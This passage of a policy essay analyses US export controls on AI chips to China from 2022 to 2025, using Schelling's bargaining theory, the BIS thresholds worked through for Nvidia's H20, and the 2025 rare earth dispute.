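# US Chip Export Controls on China: Commitment or Bargaining Chip, 2022–2025

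## What makes a policy a commitment, and what makes it a bargaining chip?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make them. American officials defended the restrictions as national security measures and said they were not negotiable. In April 2025, on the same grounds, the government also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the existing limits. In July it announced that sales could resume, though the chip had not changed. By then the two governments were bargaining over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, whose processing China dominates. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts the chip's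 release among the American concessions in that bargain, though Chinese officials denied having asked for it, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*. Either the government traded away a real security protection, or the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Which reading is right matters to anyone deciding how to respond to the next American control.

### Export controls and licences

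An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on AI chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the act as the permanent statutory basis for the bureau's rules. ECRA is one of several export control statutes, which together cover weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses (Fergusson and Kerr, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021).

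When an export requires a licence, BIS can grant it, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, so the same written rule may stop a trade entirely or let all of it through. BIS can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending named companies an "is-informed" letter. Both features let BIS tighten or loosen a control quickly.

The policy section of the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* allows the government to use export controls only after weighing their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for three purposes: to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of American security, to further foreign policy significantly, or to meet international obligations. Leverage in trade talks is not a listed purpose, though "foreign policy" could be read to include it. The same section calls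 for a system that is predictable but also flexible enough to meet new threats, and these aims conflict when a rival offers a deal.

### Commitment as giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling used the word "commitment" more narrowly than its ordinary sense of a firm intention. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a bargaining tactic whose essence is an "irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He claimed that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

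His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but a refusal to go higher is hard to believe, because the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At $18,000, the buyer would gain $2,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so they would now refuse to pay it. A seller who knows about the bet can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

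The tactic can fail in two ways that matter for export controls. A seller who does not know about the bet, or has already made a matching bet at $19,000, will not give in, and there will be no sale. If the seller can reach the third party, a modest payment may persuade them to cancel the bet. Schelling argued that contractual commitments often just move the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person is harder to find or has less reason to concede.

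He applied the idea to the American government. An executive branch that is free to strike the best deal it can get may be unable to hold any position, because its partners expect it to concede rather than break off the talks. It can hold out if a statute fixes its position and Congress clearly will not change the statute in time. By this test, chip controls begin as fairly weak commitments, because the executive branch writes them, grants the exceptions, and can usually withdraw them.

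A government can also refuse to discuss a subject. Schelling noted that an extortionate threat often has to be attached to a legitimate negotiation. If two delegations have authority to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, neither can use the talks to make a threat about another tariff. For decades the United States handled export controls roughly this way. According to CSIS, Washington never treated them as bargaining chips and changed them only when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. Just Security more cautiously describes a traditional refusal to consider bargaining over them, and the Congressional Research Service describes a past practice of rejecting Chinese attempts to do so. Such a refusal is easy to maintain but fragile, because one exception shows that the subject is negotiable.

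Schelling argued that a concession moves a party closer to its opponent's position and may also expose its earlier commitment as a fraud, making the opponent sceptical of the next one. A party that has to concede therefore looks for an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation under which it never gave up its principle. He thought principles made firmer commitments than numbers, because it is hard to explain why a number on a continuous scale could not be slightly different. This is a problem for chip controls, which rely on numerical performance thresholds. Even if the principle is "no chips that help China's military", where to draw the line is a matter of degree, and an official who wants to move it can always find a reason.

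Later work asked what sort of cost makes a stated position believable. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) separated two mechanisms. Leaders tie their hands when they create costs that they will suffer only if they back down, chiefly the anger of a domestic audience. They sink costs when they take a step at the outset, such as mobilising troops, whose cost they cannot recover whatever happens. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) pointed out that mobilisation both ties hands and sinks costs, and in its model bluffing becomes possible again. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classified costs by when they are incurred and whether they depend on what the leader does next, which added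 two more types. Instalment costs are incurred later whatever the leader does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred now, but the leader can offset them by following through.

Sales that Nvidia lost to export controls last year are a sunk cost. They may be evidence of how much the government cared about keeping the chips from China, though weaker evidence than usual because the company bore most of the loss, but they don't make the control harder to reverse. Sales that Nvidia stands to lose next year resemble instalment costs, except that lifting the control would prevent the losses, which is an argument for lifting it. Only tied hands make reversal harder, such as a statute, an angry Congress, or an ally that joined on the understanding that the control would last. In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs all made a signal more believable when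 they were high, but not when they were low.

Reiter (2025) raises a serious objection to this whole approach. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* argues that states have mostly avoided tying their hands, both during the Cold War and since, because leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and want to keep a way out. The evidence concerns war, where being stuck can do enormous harm. Being stuck with an outdated chip rule does much less harm, so the argument should apply less strongly to chips. Still, the same motive is recognisable in ECRA's call for flexibility, and it suggests that a government may fail to bind itself on chips without secretly planning to sell them.

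### Why a threat also needs an assurance

Commitment explains how a government can hold a position. To get a rival to do something, the government must also pair its threat with an assurance, a promise that compliance will end the pressure. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" can deter only if it also implies "and if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

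Assurances are easier to make credible in deterrence, where the threatening side does nothing as long as the other side behaves, and each day without action confirms the promise. They are harder in what Schelling called compellence, where the pressure begins first and stops only when the target acts. He wrote that the author of a compellent measure must be able to stop or reverse it, or the target has no inducement to comply. The measure also needs some kind of deadline. When compliance stretches over time, as with a demand for steady shipments of a metal, the coercing side also needs a pledge, a hostage, or the ability to resume the pressure.

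*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) examines why a country as powerful as the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker ones. It argues that power makes a state's threats more believable, since a strong state can more easily carry them out, but undermines its assurances, since it can also more easily come back with further demands. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping to the deals it extracts.

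The researchers tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative online survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens unspecified "active measures". The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over another group of islands or had pressed for more. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The respondents were members of the public, not officials, though the researchers expect officials to reason in the same direction.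 In a chip dispute the roles are reversed, with the United States as the stronger party. If the result carries over, Beijing would take an American threat to cut off chips seriously but doubt the promise to restore them.

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly treats assurance as a neglected kind of commitment problem. The introduction to his later book, *When Do Threats Work?*, collects estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. He attributes this to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make a threat more credible also undermine its promise to hold back. He is more pessimistic than Cebul and colleagues, who think a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats.

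Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, and each has a remedy. The coercer may have attached many demands to one punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. It can then separate the demands. Several parties may be able to punish the target, and the one negotiating may need to show that it controls the others. A concession may also reveal something new and invite another demand, in which case the coercer can disclose what it already knows. In Pauly's bleakest case, Iraq in the 1990s, the country's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that the real choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them, and he chose sanctions without them.

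The problem of having several punishers applies directly to Washington. In May 2025, around the time American and Chinese negotiators agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva, the Commerce Department warned against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world. Beijing protested that this undermined the truce. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the American negotiators knew the warning was coming.

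### Denial controls and leverage controls

An export control can serve two purposes, denial and leverage. A denial control is meant to keep a capability from a rival, whatever the rival offers, while a leverage control is meant to be lifted in exchange for a concession. Just Security draws nearly the same distinction between "foundational" controls, which are central to long-term security and not negotiable, and "transactional" ones, which a government imposes so that it has something to give back.

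A denial control is closer to what Schelling called forcible defence than to a threat, because it works by blocking the opponent. It can keep chips out of China's data centres without China's agreement, though smuggling and rival suppliers may undermine it. China can still try to persuade the government that imposed the control to lift it, so the control is stronger the harder it is to reverse. A leverage control, by contrast, must be reversible. If the government that imposed it cannot lift it, the target gains nothing by conceding, and the control only harms both sides.

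The clearest example in 2025 of an export control used for leverage was the restriction on ethane, a gas used to make plastics. The United States restricted ethane exports to China shortly before trade talks in June and agreed at those talks to lift the restriction. Ethane is widely available elsewhere and has little to do with weapons, so Just Security and CSIS both interpreted the restriction as an attempt to gain leverage. Chip controls are harder to classify because the same rule could serve either national security or leverage.

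Both kinds of control involve commitment, though. A government using a control as leverage must commit both to keeping the pressure on until it gets the concession and to lifting it afterwards. Schelling analyzed a small game with this structure, in which a player gets the desired outcome only by binding itself to both a threat and a promise. A government using a control for denial must commit to disregarding offers. A denial control is distinguished by the kind of reason that would end it, and it need not last forever. If a chip becomes obsolete, or Chinese firms can make an equally good one, the case for denial weakens and the government can drop the control without having bargained anything away.

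A government's reasons for a control are hard to observe, and its announcements are weak evidence of them. An official who holds a leverage control has a strong incentive to call it a matter of national security, because the government can then demand more in exchange for lifting it. After trading away a denial control, an official has a similar incentive to say that the item never mattered much. Better evidence is whether a demand was attached to the control, whether the item had a military use that was known beforehand, and whether anything about the threat had changed by the time the government lifted the control.

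### When would a government trade a control away?

A small calculation helps to fix these ideas. The numbers are invented and measure nothing. Let D be the value to a government of denying a chip to its rival, R the value to the government of the relief or other benefit that the rival offers, and c the penalty the government would suffer for reversing itself, whether from its legislature, its voters or its allies. The government trades the control away when

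R > D + c.

Suppose D is 6 and c is 0. The rival offers to buy extra farm goods, worth 3. The government declines because 3 is less than 6, and the control appears non-negotiable.

Then the rival stops exporting a mineral that the government's factories need, which does harm worth 10, and offers to resume exports if the government lifts the control. R is now 10, and the government accepts. Its position was 6 at the start, with the control in place and the minerals arriving. The cut-off lowered it to 6 − 10 = −4, and the deal raises it to 0, with the minerals but without the control. The government can honestly defend the deal as an improvement on −4, but it ends up 6 worse off than it started because it gave up the control to get back minerals it used to receive anyway. Without anyone lying about D, a control can be a sincere denial measure when a government imposes it and become a bargaining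 chip some months later because a rival has found a way to raise R.

With c at 5, the threshold rises to 11, so an offer of 10 fails. Reversing the control would leave the government at −5, which is worse than the −4 it gets by keeping it. The government therefore keeps the control and continues to bear the harm, which people often leave out when they talk about "firmness".

Whether the penalty was worth having depends on what the rival knew. Cutting off the minerals also hurts the rival, which loses sales and pushes customers to look for other suppliers. If it had understood in advance that an offer of 10 would fail, it might not have cut them off, and the government would still be at 6. The same logic applies to Schelling's house buyer. If the rival did not know this, or did not believe it, both sides end up in a stalemate neither wanted. The rival may also escalate. Harm of 12 would exceed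 the threshold, and the government would then give up the control and incur the penalty.

The control becomes harder for the government to keep the longer the harm lasts. Suppose 6 and 10 are monthly figures, while the penalty of 5 falls only once. Lifting the control then gains the government 4 a month, so by the second month the total gain exceeds the penalty. A burst of criticism in Congress can delay a reversal, but preventing one while the harm continues requires a penalty that also continues or is very large, or another source of the mineral to reduce R.

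For a leverage control the interesting calculation belongs to the target. Let V be what the target gains if the control goes, K what the concession costs it, p the chance it sees of the control being lifted if it concedes, and q the chance of the control being lifted even if it refuses. It concedes when

(p − q) × V > K.

If V = 8, K = 4, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the left side of the inequality is 5.6, and the target concedes. If the target comes to distrust the promise, so that p falls to 0.5, the left side drops to 2.4 and the target refuses. The left side also drops to 2.4 if the target still trusts the promise but expects the coercer to drop the control anyway, so that q rises to 0.6. An outside observer cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the target doubts the assurance or the threat. The same inequality applies to the United States when China withholds minerals and offers to release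 them.

### Three things "credibility" can mean

Much of the argument about the 2025 reversals concerns American "credibility", and the word covers at least three separate beliefs.

One is the belief that the United States will keep a control despite pressure and offers. It corresponds to a high D + c in the first calculation. It matters most to a rival deciding whether pressure is worth trying, but also to a Chinese company deciding whether to design its products around American chips or do without them.

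Another is the belief that the United States will keep a promise to lift a control. This is p in the second calculation. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* calls it coercive assurance: if you comply, I will not harm you.

The remaining belief is that the United States will stand by partners who join its controls. The Toda paper, like Cebul and colleagues, distinguishes reassurance of allies from coercive assurance, but in both works the promise to allies is military protection. With export controls, the promise is mainly about sharing the burden. An ally that stops its companies from selling to China gives up revenue and risks retaliation on the understanding that American companies will not return to the market the next year. CSIS reports that allies now worry about being left "holding the bag".

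A single act can push these beliefs in different directions. If Washington promises to allow sales of a chip and then does so, Beijing has some reason to trust the next American promise and some reason to think that the next control is negotiable too. If Washington breaks the promise, it looks like an unreliable bargainer but doesn't necessarily look firm, since it had agreed to sell. Scholars dispute how far such acts create a reputation, and whether it attaches to a country or to one president. An ally's position is simpler. The United States claimed authority over the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuits, until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The Dutch government gains very little from knowing that Washington keeps its word to Beijing if Washington has promised to relax the kind of control that Dutch companies still obey.

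## What did the controls of 2022 to January 2025 restrict, and were they meant to last?

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States had to rethink the aim of its export controls. According to the text the White House published, he said the country had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies, an approach he called a "sliding scale". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

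How long a control should last depends on which of these aims it serves. On a sliding scale, a chip becomes exportable once American companies have moved a couple of generations past it, so the limits loosen over time without any bargaining. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the chip never becomes exportable, and every relaxation departs from the policy. Sullivan also named nothing China could do to get the limits lifted, which fits a denial control better than a leverage control.

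He also used the word "durable," but about export controls in general. He had just said that the restrictions on Russia had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He argued that "robust, durable, and comprehensive" controls could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield. The speech shows that officials valued durability, but he made no promise about how long any particular chip rule would last.

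### October 2022: chips, tools, people and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip on the market, narrowly met both conditions, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most licence applications, meaning that officials start by assuming they will refuse (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

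The rule also targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. It required licences for goods going to Chinese factories that could produce logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, working-memory chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with 128 or more layers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Certain chipmaking machines needed a licence in their own right.

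BIS also restricted people, because machines are of limited use without someone to install and repair them. "US persons", a legal category including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved were foreign and otherwise outside American jurisdiction.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan, so an ordinary export control would not cover a shipment from Taiwan to China. BIS therefore used foreign direct product rules, which extend American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It wrote one for advanced chips bound for China and another for parts bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also widened an existing rule to cover 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American goods. Some of the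 28 ran supercomputers that BIS believed had a role in nuclear weapons work.

In the rule, BIS justified the restrictions by citing China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own citizens, and attached no demand to them. It also described the chip control as unilateral, to be replaced if one of the international export control groups adopted its own version.

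The chip limit had a weakness, because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Nvidia produced the A800 and later the H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the restricted chips except for slower links and, in the H800, less capacity for high-precision arithmetic. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told the House science committee that his government sources had assumed Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need the usual several years to develop a special chip for China. Nvidia instead slowed the links on an existing design, which was much quicker.

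### October 2023: the thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a revision on 17 October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that BIS had learned of chips that fell below the old limits but had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The revision dropped the condition about links and based the limit on two numbers.

The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

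TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

AI models consist largely of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. MacTOPS counts how many trillions of these operations a chip can in theory perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, one can therefore multiply the speed on the datasheet by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros in the data does not count.

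Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, leaving out any part made with an older, flat type of transistor. BIS added it so that buyers could not simply assemble the same power from a larger number of smaller chips. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Cut into eight equal pieces, each piece would score about 1,975, far below 4,800, but its density would be the same as that of the whole chip, and the density limit would catch it. (Ten pieces would score 1,580 each and escape, because the density limits apply only from a TPP of 1,600.)

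The rule has two tiers. Exporting upper-tier datacentre chips to China requires a licence, which BIS refuses by default. For the lower tier, BIS created an exception that lets exporters ship if they notify the agency and officials do not object during a 25-day review. Chips not designed or marketed for datacentres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, which protects sales of ordinary gaming hardware.

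In the revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A companion rule added more types of chipmaking machine to the controls. It also narrowed the restrictions on US persons to avoid unintended effects, according to *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

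### Working the H20 through the limits

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both lead to the same score:

296 × 8 = 2,368 and 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The article *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* reports the same figure, from a note by the research firm Bernstein. The H20 is a cut-down H100, and a table by the Wikipedia editor SHJX puts the area of the H100's die at 814 square millimetres. That is a weak source, but the result agrees with the density of 2.9 in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024):

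2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91.

The rule catches a datacentre chip if it meets any one of four conditions.

| Tier | Condition | H20 | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | No |
| Upper | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Density 2.91 | No |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP 2,368 | No, by 32 points |
| Lower | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density 2.91 | No, by 0.29 |

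The TPP threshold of 2,400 was the one that constrained the H20's design. On a die of this size, a TPP of 2,400 gives a density of 2.95, well inside the lower tier's range, so the controls would have covered the chip if it had reached 2,400. Its TPP was almost 99 percent of that limit. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H20 as designed specifically to comply.

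A slightly faster H20 would have fallen only into the lower tier, and Nvidia could still have sold it to China after notifying BIS if officials did not object. Nvidia kept the chip 32 points below that tier's threshold, which gave officials no chance to object. To stop the H20, BIS would have to change the rule or send Nvidia an is-informed letter.

Nvidia had also reversed its approach. The A800 and H800 kept most of their arithmetic and had slower links, while the H20 gave up arithmetic and kept its links, at 900 gigabytes per second, along with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. The 2023 chip limits covered neither links nor memory. Both are useful for inference, the running of a model after training, which often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data than on how quickly it can calculate. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*,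 reported that one of the new chips, which their title identifies as the H20, would run large language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. They described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Their article appeared on 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, and Nvidia already had samples. (They expected mass production within a month, while TweakTown later reported the second quarter of 2024.)

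Whether the H20 was a loophole depends on the rule's purpose. BIS wrote that it wanted to control chips useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The H20 was poor for training, with less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, so on that reading the limit worked and the H20 was a chip Washington had decided to let China have. If the aim was the largest possible lead that Sullivan described, the rule failed, because it allowed a chip that beat the H100 at running models. The two governments that later argued over the H20 could each find support in the 2023 rule.

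Because the limit was fixed, it became stricter each time the best chips improved. TweakTown gives the H100 a lead of 6.68 times over the H20. By 2025 Nvidia's best chip was the B300, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a gap of 23.6 times between it and the best chip the rules allowed, although nobody had lowered the limit for China in between. A limit that tightens this way serves the aim of a growing lead, but it also gives sellers a larger grievance every year and makes a request to "update" the number sound technical.

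### December 2024 and the diffusion rule

The next large round came on 2 December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists eight major changes, beginning with a control on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. China could make its own AI processors, but they needed this memory, whose leading suppliers were in South Korea and the United States. The control applied to memory sold separately. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it did not by itself stop exports of processors that already contained the memory, so the H20 remained legal.

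BIS also updated its list of restricted chipmaking machines and added 140 entities to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. It extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made tools that contain American technology. China responded within a day by banning exports of several minerals to the United States.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced its most ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and countries through which chips might reach it, but this rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed cut off. Most other countries faced a cap on the total processing power they could import, with exceptions for small orders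 and approved datacentre operators. The cap was about 790 million TPP (roughly 50,000 H100s) per country up to 2027. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed AI models.

The diffusion rule left the chip thresholds for China unchanged from October 2023. It threatened China's indirect routes to the chips, such as smuggling them through a third country or using a large datacentre built in one.

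Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department called the rule burdensome and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi state-backed company. China had offered nothing in return for the rescission, so this was not a case of trading a control away to a rival. But the new administration was able to end the broadest of the rules with a single announcement, and hardly anyone had yet reorganised their business around it because the compliance period was so long.

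### "We don't negotiate on matters of national security"

On a visit to Beijing in August 2023, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, gave the clearest statement that the controls were not negotiable. Chinese leaders asked her to reduce export controls on technology with possible military uses and to withdraw an order restricting American investment in certain Chinese companies. "Of course, I said no," she told reporters. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald 2023) also describes the pressure she was under after Beijing ordered operators of sensitive information systems to stop using products from the American memory maker Micron, which many saw as retaliation.

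She also had a domestic audience. Eleven days earlier, four Republican lawmakers had written to her about reports that she might join a working group with China on export controls. In *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Chinese Working Group and Tougher Export Controls*, Gallagher, McCaul and colleagues (2023) argued that export control policy towards China "should not be up for negotiation, period". They asked her to say publicly, before she left, that the controls were non-negotiable and that China should expect more of them. Two of them chaired House committees that could cause her trouble. This is close to what Fearon called tying hands, because after the letter and such a statement, a concession to Beijing would have done the administration some political damage in Congress.

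The trip produced an agreement to exchange information about export controls. Raimondo said the exchange would improve compliance and reduce miscalculation, and that holding talks did not mean making concessions. The lawmakers worried that it would give Beijing influence over American policy, but no evidence has emerged that it led to any loosening of the controls under Biden.

In October 2024 Raimondo repeated the position in a call with her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao. Delaney's *US tells China hi-tech trade limits are ‘not negotiable’* quotes the department's summary of the call, which says that "US national security is not negotiable" and describes the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a small number of technologies. This wording rules out bargaining over national security but lets Washington decide which chips affect it, so a later administration could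 decide that a given chip does not.

The administration's later actions are better evidence of its intentions than its statements. Seven weeks after Raimondo's refusal in Beijing, BIS tightened the chip limits, and eight weeks after the call with Wang it restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration left office without saying what concessions it would accept for easing the controls. A government planning to trade them away might also tighten them first to gain leverage, but it would eventually have to say what it wanted in return.

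### What would it have cost to undo the rules?

Very little in the rules prevented BIS from loosening them. BIS issued the 2022 and 2023 rules as "interim final rules", which take effect before it has dealt with public comments and which it expects to amend. It did this to act quickly, writing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. It also noted that ECRA allows it to impose controls without first publishing a proposal. BIS could loosen a rule just as quickly, and lawmakers' attempts to write limits into statute had not changed that by January 2025.

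BIS used this freedom repeatedly. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) noted that the agency had recognised the flaws in its first thresholds and substantially reworked them within a year. The law firm Wiley told clients in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) that annual expansion "may prove to be a regular process". Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) records that BIS published another rule in April 2024 to correct inadvertent errors in the October 2023 rules.

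A critic can take this as a sign that the policy had no fixed content. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that officials never clearly defined "advanced" and changed the criteria each time Nvidia redesigned a chip. He points out that in October 2022 they set the threshold for advanced logic at 14 and 16 nanometres, when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5, and he says that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis. Triolo advises companies on technology policy at a consultancy, and firms that sell to China have an interest in this argument, but his account of the sequence of events is accurate.

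The main revisions of the chip limits, though, tightened them in response to workarounds. A government that cared only about appearing tough could have left the 2022 limits alone and let Nvidia sell the H800, so the redrafting suggests that officials placed a high value on denying China the chips. Companies and foreign governments also learned from the revisions to treat any particular numerical limit as provisional, so a later administration's decision to change one would not by itself look like a broken promise.

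Exceptions for allied companies raise a different doubt. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan all had chip factories in China that depended on American machines. BIS promised to consider licences for factories with American or allied owners case by case, taking account of their technology, customers and compliance plans. The Korean companies received one-year authorisations in October 2022 and open-ended ones a year later. So the administration did loosen its restrictions to avoid harming allies. It did this for partners rather than for China, and the factories remained under allied ownership, but Beijing could see that the administration would soften a control if it did enough harm to allied companies.

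In December 2024 the United States made exceptions part of an explicit exchange with allies. It gave Japan and the Netherlands exemptions from its new rules on chipmaking tools and, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), expected related controls from them in return. This bargaining probably made the policy more durable, and it came closer than anything else the Biden administration did to binding later administrations, because the two allies would now have reason to object to a reversal.

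The allied controls covered chipmaking tools. No ally had comparable limits on AI chips, because American companies dominated the design of those chips and Washington could control them alone. That made the American chip limits easy to impose in 2022 and equally easy to lift, since a reversal would not embarrass an ally that had passed a matching law.

Beijing also had the precedent of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. The company had admitted the year before to illegally sending American goods to Iran and North Korea, and the department found that it had then lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. On 13 May President Trump wrote that he and Xi Jinping were working to get the company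 back into business quickly. The next day he linked the case to the larger trade deal he was negotiating with China. In June the department agreed to suspend the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow, new management and a compliance team chosen by the department.

The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban on ZTE, but Congress dropped that provision from the final version and let the reversal stand. The bill that became law also contained ECRA, the statute behind the later chip controls.

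The ZTE ban is an imperfect parallel to the 2022 rules. It punished one company for breaking the law, and a fine is a normal way to settle such a case, whereas the 2022 rules denied a technology to a whole country regardless of what its companies had done. Still, the ZTE case is hard to reconcile with CSIS's view that Washington had never treated export controls as bargaining chips. Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, had reversed the ban within weeks, linked the reversal to trade, and withstood objections from his own party in Congress.

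In the earlier inequality, R > D + c, the Biden officials acted as if D, the value of denial, was high, and they turned down the offers they received. But those offers were modest, and nobody had yet tested the policy with a threat on the scale of the 2025 rare earth cut-off. The officials did much less to raise c, the penalty for reversal. For AI chips, the penalty was mainly anger in Congress, and the lawmakers who had demanded firmness from Raimondo were Republicans, who would now have to direct that anger at a Republican president. The high value placed on D was the judgement of particular officials, most of whom left the government on 20 January 2025.

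## How did rare earths give China something to trade?

When Chinese leaders asked Raimondo in 2023 to loosen the export controls, refusing did the United States little harm. In April 2025 Beijing began to ration metals and magnets that American factories could hardly buy anywhere else. Ten weeks later negotiators from the two countries met in London, where the United States agreed to lift some of its newest export controls and China agreed to issue more export licences.

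### A small market that can stop large factories

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Their ores are fairly common, but separating the metals from one another is expensive and dirty. The world spent only $3.5 billion on rare earths in 2024, compared with more than $600 billion on semiconductors, according to Robyn Mak, a Reuters columnist writing in The Sun.

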